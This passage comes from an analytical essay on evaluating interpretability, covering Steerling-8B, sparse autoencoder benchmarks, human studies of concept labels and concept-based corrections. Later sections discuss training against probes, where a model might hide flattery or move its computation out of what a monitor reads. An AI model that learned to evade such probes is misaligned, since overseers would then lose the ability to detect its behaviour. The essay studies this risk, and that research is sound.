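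But the restriction also lets developers determine which failures count by choosing how to train the model. Under the definition, the failed steering test was no evidence that the pretraining checkpoint's explanations were unfaithful, because adding vectors only became a supported intervention during mid-training. If an outsider finds that a model responds badly to some new kind of edit, developers can always reply that the edit isn't supported yet.

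The excluded cases include some that users care about. A model trained on graded concept values may have had no exact 0 or 1 in its training data, yet entering 0 or 1 is the most natural way to correct it. The robot models lost accuracy under this kind of correction, and classifying the correction as invalid would do little to reassure someone using such a model.

If the response loss has rewarded a model for activating the concept that someone adds, a high activation after steering is unsurprising, because the model was trained to produce it. Testing an intervention that was left out of training avoids this problem, but the result can be hard to interpret because the model never trained on that intervention.

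Developers could take a middle course by running the steering phases on most of the concepts and testing on the rest. The model would then have been trained on the same kind of intervention, but not on the particular ones tested. They could also train on one concept at a time and test on pairs. If steering still worked, the model would have learned something general about responding to its concept vectors, and the test would satisfy a reasonable reading of the validity condition.

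### Do the trained quantities predict usefulness?

Research on sparse autoencoders offers more evidence, because several groups have compared the training objective of these networks with what people want from them. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the hidden state accurately using few features. Training uses no concept labels, so any test of whether a feature matches a named concept is a held-out test.

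AxBench compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two language models from Google, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 500 concepts per task, another language model wrote examples that expressed the concept. Most of the competing methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. One of the simplest subtracts the average hidden state of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it, and uses the difference as the concept's vector. Methods like this were the best at detecting concepts. Prompting worked best for steering the models, followed by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

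The paper's new method trained a single vector for detection and steering together and was competitive at both. This is consistent with Steerling-8B, whose steering improved after its developers trained for it.

AxBench, however, tested each feature together with a label written by a language model, so a good feature with a poor label would fail. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, and sparse autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, on the same benchmark. Some of the original failure therefore came from how features were chosen and labelled, not from what the autoencoder had learned. But the supervised procedure needs labelled data, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

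In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. The Matryoshka design trains features at several levels of detail together. It was slightly worse than the leading designs at the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity that the autoencoders are trained on, but in the usual range of sparsity it was best on five of the eight measures. The researchers conclude that improving the trained quantities does not reliably improve practical performance, and they call the trade-off "necessary but not sufficient".

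*SAEBench* also reports that most designs became worse at keeping concepts apart as the number of features increased from about 4,000 to 65,000. Over the same range, reconstruction improved for every design, and so did the scores that a language model gave for how easily it could describe the features. One reason for the worse separation is absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. A feature for words that start with S might work on 95 percent of them and miss the rest because more specific features activate instead. Guide Labs' scaling curves cover only scores on held-out text, so they don't show whether Steerling-8B's design becomes easier to steer as it grows.

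*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports on autoencoders trained to preserve the language model's text predictions when it runs on the rebuilt hidden states. They preserved those predictions as well as the other autoencoders did, but scored notably worse on several *SAEBench* measures.

Some of these measures are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of them, partly by training autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Two measures of how cleanly features separate concepts failed badly. Both work by deleting the features most relevant to a concept and observing the effect on small classifiers. With 500 features deleted, both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder had trained. One was also negatively correlated with true quality when it deleted many features.

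This weakens the case against the trained quantities but does not remove it. Both faulty measures contributed to the Matryoshka design's lead and to the apparent decline with size. However, the same design also led on a test of changing one fact about a city without changing others, and one part of that test was among the more repeatable measures in Chanin's audit. Even a well-chosen held-out test is inadequate if its scores are mostly noise or measure something other than what was intended.

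### How developers use up a held-out test

A test stops being held out once developers use it to make decisions, even if its data never enter training. Suppose that chance alone moves a model's steering score on 72 concepts up or down by about 0.07 (one standard deviation), and that developers try ten equally good versions and keep the one that scores best. On average, its score would be about 0.11 too high. This apparent gain, which reflects no real improvement, would be nearly as large as Steerling-8B's improvement from 1.020 to 1.148.

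Chanin found conditions under which this could easily happen. He trained four slightly different versions of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven simply measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best for each starting point. A researcher who ran such a benchmark once would still get a ranking and might publish the top version as an improvement. Others would then build on it, and in Chanin's words, "effort flows into changes that look better on a noisy proxy but are not".

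Fresh data can correct this problem. Wu and colleagues used it on a small scale, choosing the steering strength on half of their instructions and scoring it on the other half. Testing Steerling-8B on a new random sample of concepts would show whether an improvement had depended on the original 72.

Holding out concepts would not help when developers have trained for the test itself. Guide Labs found that its model steered badly, wrote losses that rewarded good steering, and ran the test again. This was sensible engineering and gave users a better model, but only the first test showed how the model would respond to an intervention it had not been trained for. Testing steering on new concepts would not restore that information, because the model has now been trained for steering in general. Getting it again would require a different kind of intervention, which would also stop providing it if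 developers then trained on that intervention.

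## Studies with people

Direct evidence of a model's legibility has to come from people who try to predict, check or correct what the model does, but most studies have given people an easier task. A developer can run tests on held-out text, concepts and interventions without learning whether anyone understands the model.

### Five tasks and what they measure

| Task | Example | What success shows | How it can mislead |
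|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a label | Does "ranked-choice voting" fit the words "ballot", "runoff" and "candidate"? | The label is plausible | Vague or slightly wrong labels can seem plausible too |
| Name a concept unprompted | What would you call these words? | The words suggest a meaning without any hint | People who don't know the subject can't name a good concept |
| Spot an intruder | Which word doesn't belong with the others? | The words belong together | The intruder may stand out for another reason, such as being more familiar |
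| Predict the model | What will the model write after someone switches this concept off? | The explanation helps with new cases | People may predict well from common sense alone |
| Find and fix an error | Which concept value is wrong, and does correcting it improve the answer? | The explanation is useful in practice | People may already know the right answer |

Only the last two tasks concern what the model does. The others test whether a set of words or images is clear, which it could be even if the concept had no effect on the output.

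Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, propose a simple measure for the prediction task:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Suppose people try to predict how the knee X-ray model will grade new images. They are right 70 percent of the time when they see only the image and 78 percent when they also see the model's concept values. The explanation utility is 8 percentage points. Reporting only the 78 percent would credit the explanation with what people could work out from the image alone. The utility can be negative if the explanation misleads people.

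For the last task in the table, the survey applies the same subtraction to the share of errors that people fix. It also recommends checking whether different people interpret an explanation in the same way, although people can agree on a wrong interpretation. Barez and colleagues warn that such studies are expensive and that the results depend on who takes part. An explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean little to a doctor.

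### The Atlas study

Guide Labs ran a human study of the names a language model had written for its Atlas concepts. Madsen and colleagues wanted to rule out names that sound fluent but describe patterns nobody would recognise. They say a language model cannot settle this, because it might approve such names too.

The participants judged names against "lifted words", the words most strongly associated with a concept in the text that carries its label:

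lift = frequency of the word in chunks with the label / frequency of the word in all chunks

If "ballot" makes up one word in 200 in the chunks labelled "ranked-choice voting" and one in 20,000 overall, its lift is 100. A word like "the" has a lift of about 1. The researchers filtered out words that were too rare to give a reliable ratio.

In Phase 1, nine people saw lists of lifted words for 100 concepts, without the Atlas names. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They gave 303 responses, about three per concept. The rating was 4 or 5 in 55 percent of responses, 3 in 27 percent, and 1 or 2, meaning that the words were incoherent or noisy, in 17 percent. Agreement was moderate. About 43 percent of the variation in ratings came from differences between concepts, and the rest came from people rating the same concept differently.

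In Phase 2, 8 people rated how well several candidate names fitted the same lists, for 34 of the concepts. The candidates normally included the Atlas name, two names that other people had written in Phase 1, and two distractors, which were the names of different but similar concepts. One distractor came from a nearby place in a subject classification and the other had a similar meaning according to an embedding model. In a few cases a deliberately generic name filled a gap. The 1,025 ratings gave these averages:

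| Candidate name | Average fit (1 to 5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas name | 3.98 | 205 |
| Name written by a person | 3.50 | 402 |
| Distractor with a similar meaning | 2.72 | 205 |
| Distractor from a nearby subject | 2.08 | 205 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

Phase 2 was well designed. The names appeared in random order, the raters did not know each name's source, and nobody rated a name they had written. The distractors make the result much more convincing than approval alone would be, because people who accepted any plausible name would have rated the distractors highly too. In paired comparisons, the Atlas name beat a name written by a person with a probability of 0.62, where 0.5 would be a tie.

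This doesn't mean that language models are generally better than people at naming concepts, because the people had only a list of words, while the language model had seen the tags behind each concept. The tags would help most with technical subjects, which the participants may not have known well.

Madsen and colleagues also found that the Atlas names beat people's names by about 0.5 points on lists that people had found fairly or very coherent, but by only 0.22 on the least coherent ones. They take this as a sign that the language model named real patterns, because a model that invented plausible names for anything should have had a similar lead on all lists. A simpler explanation may be that no name fits an incoherent list well, which leaves less room for one name to beat another.

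The sample was small for a library of 33,732 concepts. All eight raters scored the same 20 concepts, which accounts for 160 of the 205 sets of ratings, so the Phase 2 averages mostly describe those 20. The 55 percent from Phase 1 isn't an estimate for the whole library either, because the researchers took ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest. As a result, science makes up 10 percent of the sample but 38 percent of the library. Madsen and colleagues say that the study does not certify every concept.

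A more basic limit is that the lifted words come from the labelled text, not from Steerling-8B. The participants never saw when the model activates a concept or which words its vectors promote, and they did not predict its behavior. Guide Labs could have run the same study before training the model, so the results do not depend on what the model learned.

### From the study to a judging model

Madsen and colleagues nevertheless use the study to justify letting the language model Mistral judge label agreement. They argue that because people recognise the meaning in lists of words and endorse the Atlas names for those lists, a language model can stand in for people when the lists come from a trained model.

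The first two steps have fair support, but the last doesn't follow from them. The study shows that people's ratings favour the Atlas names. It doesn't show whether Mistral's ratings agree with people's. Guide Labs compared the two only on passages of text, not on lists of words.

The change of evidence also matters because the label-agreement score is meant to test whether the vectors are well trained. A well-trained vector should promote many of a concept's lifted words, but those words are the same whether the vector promotes "ballot" and "runoff" or "ballot" and "breakpoints".

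The distractors also show that people can easily give a high rating to a wrong name with a similar meaning. These names averaged 2.72, with a standard deviation of 1.30. If the ratings were roughly normal, about a quarter of them would have been 4 or 5. Mistral, which is given only the correct name, may rate just as leniently.

Guide Labs could test the missing step with little extra work. Mistral could rate the same names and lists that people rated, to see whether it gives the same distractors low ratings. People could also rate a few hundred of the trained vectors' own word lists. These tests would be worth running because topic-model researchers once adopted an automated substitute for human judgments and later found that its results no longer matched them.

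### A precedent from topic models

A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into topics, based on which words tend to occur together. Each topic gives every word a probability, and people usually read the most probable words to see what the topic is about. In the 2000s, researchers mostly judged these models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents it did not train on. They generally assumed that a good model's topics would also make sense to a reader.

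*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) tested this assumption with word intrusion. Participants saw the five most probable words of a topic, plus an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and tried to find the intruder. This should be easy with "ballot", "runoff", "candidate", "turnout", "voter" and "glacier", but if the six words are unrelated, people can only guess and will be right one time in six. In a second task, participants looked for a topic that did not belong to a document. The participants were crowdworkers, and the study compared three kinds of topic model, according to Mayhew's (2013) lecture slides on the paper.

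Chang and colleagues found that topic models with better held-out likelihood sometimes had less meaningful topics. Topic models are trained to increase likelihood, so this was a case where doing better on the training objective, measured on new data, didn't help readers.

Researchers then looked for an automated score that would agree with people. In 2014, Jey Han Lau and colleagues found that some measures of word co-occurrence did, and the field settled on one called normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two words a and b,

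NPMI = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −ln P(a, b)

The probabilities come from counting how often each word appears, and how often both appear close together, in a reference collection such as Wikipedia. If each word appears in 1 percent of passages and both appear in 0.1 percent, they occur together ten times as often as expected by chance, and their NPMI is 2.3 / 6.9 = 0.33. A topic's score combines the NPMI values for every pair of its top words.

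By 2021, neural networks had largely replaced the older statistical models in this research. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested this systematically with people. Only 28 percent of those that used automated coherence clearly identified the reference collection, although the choice of collection affects how well the score agrees with people's judgments. Just 13 percent had tuned all the models they compared.

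The neural models scored higher, but they also produced a different kind of topic. With 50 topics from Wikipedia articles, the average NPMI was 0.256 for a neural model and 0.156 for a classical one. One of the classical model's highest-scoring topics was "album, band, music, song, released", with an NPMI of 0.285. One of the neural model's was "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae", with 0.456. The words in the second topic almost always appear together, so its score is high, but a reader has to know some biology to see how they are related.

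Hoyle and colleagues suspected that Goodhart's law applied. Some of the new NPMI scores were outside the range that Lau and colleagues had compared with people's judgments. Many neural models also use word representations that are mathematically close to tables of mutual information, so they can score well on NPMI without explaining the documents any better.

Hoyle and colleagues prepared the text in the same way for one classical and two neural models, tried 164 settings for each, and kept the versions with the highest NPMI, an automated measure of topic coherence. Crowdworkers then rated the topics on a three-point scale and tried to spot intruders, words that didn't belong to a topic. They also said whether they knew the words, since a topic unfamiliar to one person may be coherent to another. In some comparisons, one model was better by NPMI but the crowdworkers' results showed no clear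 winner.

This shows that a score can rise by an amount developers treat as progress without a matching improvement for readers. It does not show that the neural topics were worse. Choosing models and settings by their NPMI, and publishing the ones that scored best, may have been enough to cause the mismatch.

Guide Labs' lifted words rely on the same statistic, because the logarithm of a word's lift is its pointwise mutual information with the label. A vector that collects such words can therefore have the same strengths and weaknesses as the neural topics. It may promote words that are very specific to a concept but familiar only to specialists. A language model that knows all the words would give the vector a high score, but a typical user might not be able to name the concept.

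Topic-model researchers have since also turned to language models. *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024) uses them to evaluate topics automatically. Language models could recognise "basidia" where many people would not, so their agreement with people needs checking on the newest topic models, as NPMI's did.

### Pointing at a feature and naming it

Tests with people can also have weaknesses. In a common test for vision models, participants see images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Someone who guesses should be right half the time.

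Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, checked this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about the feature. People were still right 60.0 percent of the time for one model and 53.6 percent for another, because they could work out what the feature was not. In an earlier study with informative examples, people had been right 83 and 80 percent of the time for the same models. Subtracting the new baselines turns the first model's 3-point lead into a deficit of about 3 points.

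The researchers replaced the choice between two images with tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. For each feature, participants saw an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, with heat maps of where it is active in them. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Another group described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence.

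The score for a click accounts for how much of the photograph the feature covers. A click on a spot with average activation gets 0.5, and a click on the most active spot gets 1. For instance, if the average activation is higher than that of 80 percent of the pixels, a click at the 90th percentile is halfway between average and best, and gets 0.75. The researchers used other models to measure how well each description matched the feature's images and how similar different people's descriptions were.

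They tested six models, using sparse autoencoders to extract the features. Two were supervised models trained to classify labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, general-purpose networks trained on images alone or on images with text. They collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed about 13,400 of them, from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

| Model | Type | Click score (× 100) | Match with images | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
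|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of matching size, on every measure except confidence. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and the least agreement. A study that only asked people whether they understood the features would therefore have ranked DINOv2 first.

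The result gives some support to training with labels, since the models that learned from labels had the clearest features. But the test may have favoured these models, because the photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and the researchers chose features that mattered for ImageNet's categories.

Colin and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' performance on three vision tasks and found no significant correlation. They conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability. Six models are too few to establish this, because with so few a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. The correlations with classification and segmentation (dividing an image into objects) were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so a moderate trade-off remains possible. The study does show that the better-performing models did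 not have clearer features.

Clear features tended to be concentrated in a small part of the image. This property, called locality, correlated with the three measures of interpretability at 0.82 to 0.99. Colin and colleagues suggest training for it and point to DINOv3, whose training objective encourages local features. People scored almost 9 points higher when clicking to locate DINOv3's features than DINOv2's, but their descriptions of the features matched the images only slightly better (0.260 against 0.259). This is one pair of models that differ in other ways too, but the improvement was largest on the measure closest to what training had encouraged.

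### Using concepts to correct a model

Knowing where a feature is active is a kind of prediction about the feature rather than the model's answer. Interventions on concept bottleneck models are a more practical test, though researchers often simulate them. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that writes a caption for an image and then classifies the caption. In a test called "human intervention", the researchers added a concept typical of the correct class to each caption, which raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points. The test needs no person, and it uses the correct answer to choose the concept, which a real user could not do.

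Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked people to change a model's concept values. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs of skin conditions with help from the model, which was right on 70 percent of them. Seven of the doctors made a total of 93 changes, but only 14 of those changes altered the model's answer. The doctors who made changes were right 78.6 percent of the time, and the others 78.0 percent.

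In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with a model suggesting moves. Players who saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards, made better decisions than those who saw only its suggestions. Changing the concept values did not significantly improve accuracy any further, but it made players agree with the model more often. Furby and colleagues warn that this agreement can reflect misplaced trust.

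The corrections also had a weaker effect than simulations suggest. People usually made the concept values more accurate, but the model's answers mostly did not improve, except in the version of the blackjack model that made more mistakes. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and its users gave weight to different concepts.

These groups had only about 13 players each. A larger study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), had 705 participants. They classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate in one experiment and sparrows as one of two species in the other. Each person judged ten items with one of four levels of help. The model got eight of the ten right.

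| What participants saw | Correct, emails | Correct, birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

The concepts added only 2 to 4 points compared with showing people the model's answer alone, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The gain over no help was 7 to 10 points, but most of that came from seeing the model's answer. The teams were also barely more accurate than the model on its own, which was right 80 percent of the time.

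Average accuracy obscures how much an explanation helps when the model is wrong, which is when it matters most. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only its answer. The model was wrong on only two items in ten, so this 13-point advantage adds less than 3 points to average accuracy.

In the bird task, people changed 33 percent of the wrong concept values and 5 percent of the correct ones. They were right on 88 percent of the birds for which they had made a change, against 79 percent of the others. For emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, corrections made no difference to accuracy. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Without these people, accuracy on birds with adjustable concepts was 86 percent, significantly better than with the answer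 alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to change concepts may simply be more motivated, but doubt that this explains the whole effect, since leaving out those who never changed any made no difference for emails.

They conclude that concepts help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise, and people actively use them. Their models had only six concepts, and for the birds they checked by hand that each concept's labels were correct and the relevant features were visible. Steerling-8B can use up to 160 concepts for a single token, and most of them have no name. Furby and colleagues cite a finding that people prefer to see no more than 32 concepts.

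No published study appears to test whether people can predict or correct Steerling-8B, or any other language model trained on a similar set of scores. The skin, card, email and bird models learned their concepts from labels, so their training targeted detection. But the studies of these models were not designed to test whether people do better with a model that has a higher detection score.

Furby and colleagues' blackjack data come closest, because they used two models, which detected 99.8 and 96.4 percent of concepts correctly. Seeing the concepts raised players' accuracy by 6.4 points with the better model (from 84.6 to 91.0 percent) and by 3.3 points with the other (from 78.1 to 81.4 percent). A developer would hope for a difference in this direction, but each of these averages is uncertain by about 2 or 3 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

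A study of Steerling-8B could use two checkpoints with different scores. Participants would read a passage and the model's continuation, then predict which of two words becomes less likely when someone switches off the concept "ranked-choice voting". Half of them would also see the concept contributions. If the explanation raised correct predictions from 60 to 70 percent, about 350 answers in each group would usually be enough to detect the increase. Detecting a 10-point difference in explanation utility between the checkpoints would take about 700 answers in each of four groups, or more if each person answers several questions. The total of about 2,800 is well below the 6,959 answers that Bogani and colleagues analysed.

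## Does training on a transparency metric make models less legible?

A study with two checkpoints could also find that people predict the model's behavior less accurately at the checkpoint with the better scores. Critics of training on interpretability tools worry about two outcomes. The first is an empty gain, where the score rises but the model stays as hard to understand as before. The second is displacement, where the score rises because the computation that drives the model's behavior has moved to parts of the model the tool doesn't measure. An empty gain wastes the developer's effort, but displacement is worse because people who trust the tool then understand the model less than before.

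### How to tell an empty gain from displacement

The trained score rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A comparison requires a twin, a model with the same design and data but without the metric in its loss, and a measure that neither model was trained on. One candidate is explanation utility, which is how much people's predictions improve when they can see the explanation. The figures below are invented.

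| Model | Trained score | Explanation utility |
|---|---|---|
| Twin without the metric in its loss | 0.60 | 8 points |
| With the metric, empty gain | 0.90 | 8 points |
| With the metric, displacement | 0.90 | 3 points |
| With the metric, real improvement | 0.90 | 15 points |

A drop in utility alone doesn't prove displacement, because extra training can damage a model in other ways. Displacement also implies that the model does its task as well as before, that changing the named variables affects its answers less, and that another tool can find the missing information elsewhere in the network.

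For its scaling study, Guide Labs already trained ordinary versions of both model families, which differed from the interpretable ones only in having no concept layer. Madsen and colleagues argue that a model with built-in interpretability should be measurably more interpretable than one without it. But Guide Labs compared the two versions only on how well they predicted text. Its four scores can't be used to test the claim, because an ordinary model has no concept layer to score. Probes and sparse autoencoders work on both kinds of model, so they could show whether the concept losses made the main network easier or harder to read.

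### The objection to Steerling-8B

Suppose a developer uses a probe to detect flattery and then trains the model to lower the probe's reading. The reading falls, either because the model flatters less or because the probe has stopped detecting flattery. The developer can no longer use the probe to find out which. Some people in AI safety call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

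In a 2026 forum post about Guide Labs' release of Steerling-8B, a reader suggested that the company had done something similar by using a loss that aligns the model's activations with labelled concepts. The reader warned that this could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The reader was openly sceptical, but asked for corrections and for the views of interpretability researchers.

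Steerling-8B's detection loss differs from the flattery probe example because it penalises the model for failing to show a labelled concept. Suppose a passage contains flattery and the model's "flattery" variable has an activation k. A developer who wants less flattery might use the loss −ln(1 − k). Lowering k from 0.9 to 0.1 then cuts the loss from 2.30 to 0.11, even if the text is as flattering as ever. Steerling-8B's detection loss is −ln k when flattery is labelled as present, so the same change raises the loss from 0.11 to 2.30. But if the annotator missed a concept, the detection loss rewards the model for keeping that concept's variable inactive.

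In pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses couldn't train the main network to hide information either, because they adjusted only the unknown part. From mid-training on, however, Guide Labs also penalised correlation between the known part and the residual. The residual comes from the main network, so this penalty can influence the network. In principle, the network could lower the penalty by encoding the same information non-linearly, which the penalty doesn't detect.

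The architecture also rules out the literal claim that named concepts have no effect. Switching off the concept "ranked-choice voting" while leaving everything else unchanged lowers the logit of "ballot" by the amount the concept had added.

The condition "leaving everything else alone" matters, though. If someone switched the concept off and then recalculated the residual, the residual would gain exactly what the concept had lost, and the logit of "ballot" wouldn't change. In principle, a concept layer could therefore give a better-looking breakdown of the same hidden state without changing the prediction, which is close to the worry in the forum post.

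Randomly dropping the residual during training reduces this danger, and the trained model does nearly as well on several benchmarks without the residual. But the unnamed concepts remain. In an earlier description of the design, Ismail and colleagues wrote that it "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but predictions could also go through the unnamed ones.

Only part of the objection still holds. A good detection score doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute to a decision, so the score could improve without the model becoming more legible. Displacement would require the concept losses to have made the main network harder to read than an ordinary model's, and no one has published that comparison.

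### An outside attempt to correct the model

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outsiders could correct Steerling-8B through its concepts. The model was given 400 medical cases, of which 144 described a hazard that needed action. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients. The model flagged 51 of the hazards (35 percent) and 78 of the 256 harmless cases (30 percent).

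The researchers then tried to correct the mistakes. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between the hazards the model had caught and those it had missed, and set those activations to various values. Among the doctor's cases, setting them to zero corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards (20 percent) but lost 25 of 47 correct detections (53 percent). Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and lost 29, which was not significantly different. Setting the chosen concepts to the 95th percentile of their activations among caught hazards did slightly better than setting them to zero, correcting 19 and losing 24.

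Several features of the experiment weaken its support for the forum post. The model could hardly tell hazards from harmless cases to begin with, so it may have had little relevant knowledge for the concepts to bring out. The researchers also selected the 20 concepts by their activations, not their names, and the average difference in activation was only 0.002, so the concepts may have had nothing to do with medical danger.

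Chance may explain many of the changed answers. The baseline answers were sampled randomly, so the model could answer the same case differently on a second attempt. It flagged 36 percent of the doctor's hazards. If each answer were an independent draw with that probability, a second attempt would correct 36 percent of the misses and lose 64 percent of the detections. The figures for random concepts were 31 and 62 percent. Running the model twice without any intervention would show how much of the effect came from sampling.

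Basu and colleagues also report that 99.92 percent of concept activations were below 0.01, and infer that the concepts contribute negligibly to the model's representation. But Steerling-8B uses at most 32 of its 33,732 known concepts at each position, so at least 99.9 percent of them should be inactive by design, and the few active ones can still contribute a lot.

The study shows that a good contribution score didn't let these users correct the model. A method applied after training worked somewhat better on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. Adding a vector calculated from its hidden states corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost only 4 of 65 detections. But the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what the concept losses did.

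Guide Labs has more encouraging evidence that editing concepts changes the output. Its chief executive, Adebayo, reports in his essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised March 2026) that suppressing concepts reduced harmful answers from 80 to 29 percent, a larger reduction than the company got by fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples. Suppression applies no training pressure, so it can't cause the model to hide anything. But the suppression method that Madsen and colleagues later described also directly lowers the logits of related words. If Guide Labs used that method here, harmful words would become less likely even if the named concept had played no part in the original answer.

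### When a model can satisfy the tool cheaply

A more general reply to the critics is that the danger depends on how easily a model can satisfy a tool without really changing. Suppose giving up flattery would raise a model's main loss by 0.30, while representing flattery in a form that the probe misses would raise it by only 0.02. If satisfying the probe takes 0.50 off the total loss, both changes lower the total overall, but hiding the flattery lowers it more. Now suppose the probe reads a feature the model needs for many other tasks, so that changing the feature's form would raise the main loss by 0.80. Then only giving up flattery would lower the total loss. If satisfying the probe took off just 0.01, neither change would lower it.

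The reasoning is sound, but training proceeds by small steps and may never find the easiest solution. Developers also rarely know how difficult each solution is for a model to learn. The limited evidence suggests that models often have other ways to represent a concept. In the guided sparse autoencoders that Härle and colleagues trained, for instance, other features could still detect a concept almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder's best feature. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a score can improve while the behaviour persists, but that under other conditions the behaviour improved and the property stayed readable. This mixed result supports neither a blanket ban on such training nor a general assurance that it is safe.

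### Goodfire's case for guiding training

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to control what a model learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes an example in which a model trains on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate, and both gets better at maths and starts to talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can split each training update into named features, such as arithmetic and pirate speech. The developer could then keep the maths and reject the pirate speech without collecting new data.

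Goodfire concedes to critics that simply deleting the pirate direction from each update doesn't work, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns to represent it another way. Its principle is therefore "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that calculates how each parameter should change). As evidence that this is possible, the company describes a project to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The detector that guided training ran on a frozen copy of the model, and it could still find hallucinations in the trained model after billions of tokens.

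That result is evidence against displacement for one behaviour and one detector, but it doesn't show that the model as a whole became easier to understand. Goodfire also says its techniques have so far mostly handled fairly simple behaviours, and that the meaning of a model's parts can drift during training, which would make the tools out of date.

The essay also proposes measuring progress directly, by whether interpretability tools can make training produce the desired result. This is a good measure of control, but a developer could reliably remove pirate speech and still be unable to explain the model's answers.

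If the same tools guide training and check the result, the check is no longer independent. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and keeping slower, more thorough ones for a final test. How well this works depends on how often both tools fail in the same runs. Suppose a model misleads the training tool in 20 percent of runs. If the test tool fails independently at the same rate, both fail in 4 percent of runs. If it fails in 80 percent of the runs where the training tool failed, both fail in 16 percent of all runs. Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability tools may share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how different they can be.

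### Does an ordinary model have any reason to be interpretable?

Guide Labs argues that ordinary training is worse. It rewards only prediction, so, according to Madsen and colleagues, the resulting representations "have no reason to be interpretable". Adebayo compares explaining such a model afterwards to reading tea leaves. He cites a model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on Manhattan taxi routes. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its internal states had impossible roads. He also cites a test of 15 methods for marking the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. The methods still produced plausible pictures after researchers replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers.

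These examples show that good predictions don't guarantee a sensible internal structure and that a plausible explanation may be wrong, but they don't show that ordinary models lack interpretable structure. In the image test, the earlier layers were intact and could still pick out the object. Basu and colleagues found that a simple probe on Qwen's hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2 percent, although nobody had trained Qwen to make that distinction readable. Tigges and colleagues' finding that individual neurons can be concise and predictable also suggests that ordinary models can have interpretable structure.

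Training a model to predict text encourages it, to some extent, to represent recognisable concepts. For example, a model that represents a passage's topic as ranked-choice voting can better predict the word "ballot". The claim that ordinary training doesn't guarantee a readable representation is well supported, but it doesn't follow that adding a transparency loss would guarantee one. Training would push the model to lower that loss, which it might do without making its representation more readable.

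Madsen and colleagues also argue that, because models with equal accuracy can work differently inside, an explanation found after training may describe only the model that one run happened to produce. Guide Labs fixes the concept library in advance, so every run has a variable called "ranked-choice voting". The stable names are useful for comparing models, but the meanings may still differ, because each run's variable could carry different extra information. One test would be to train the smaller versions of Steerling-8B twice from different starting points and compare which concepts explain the same predictions.

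### How the training recipe changes what tools can read

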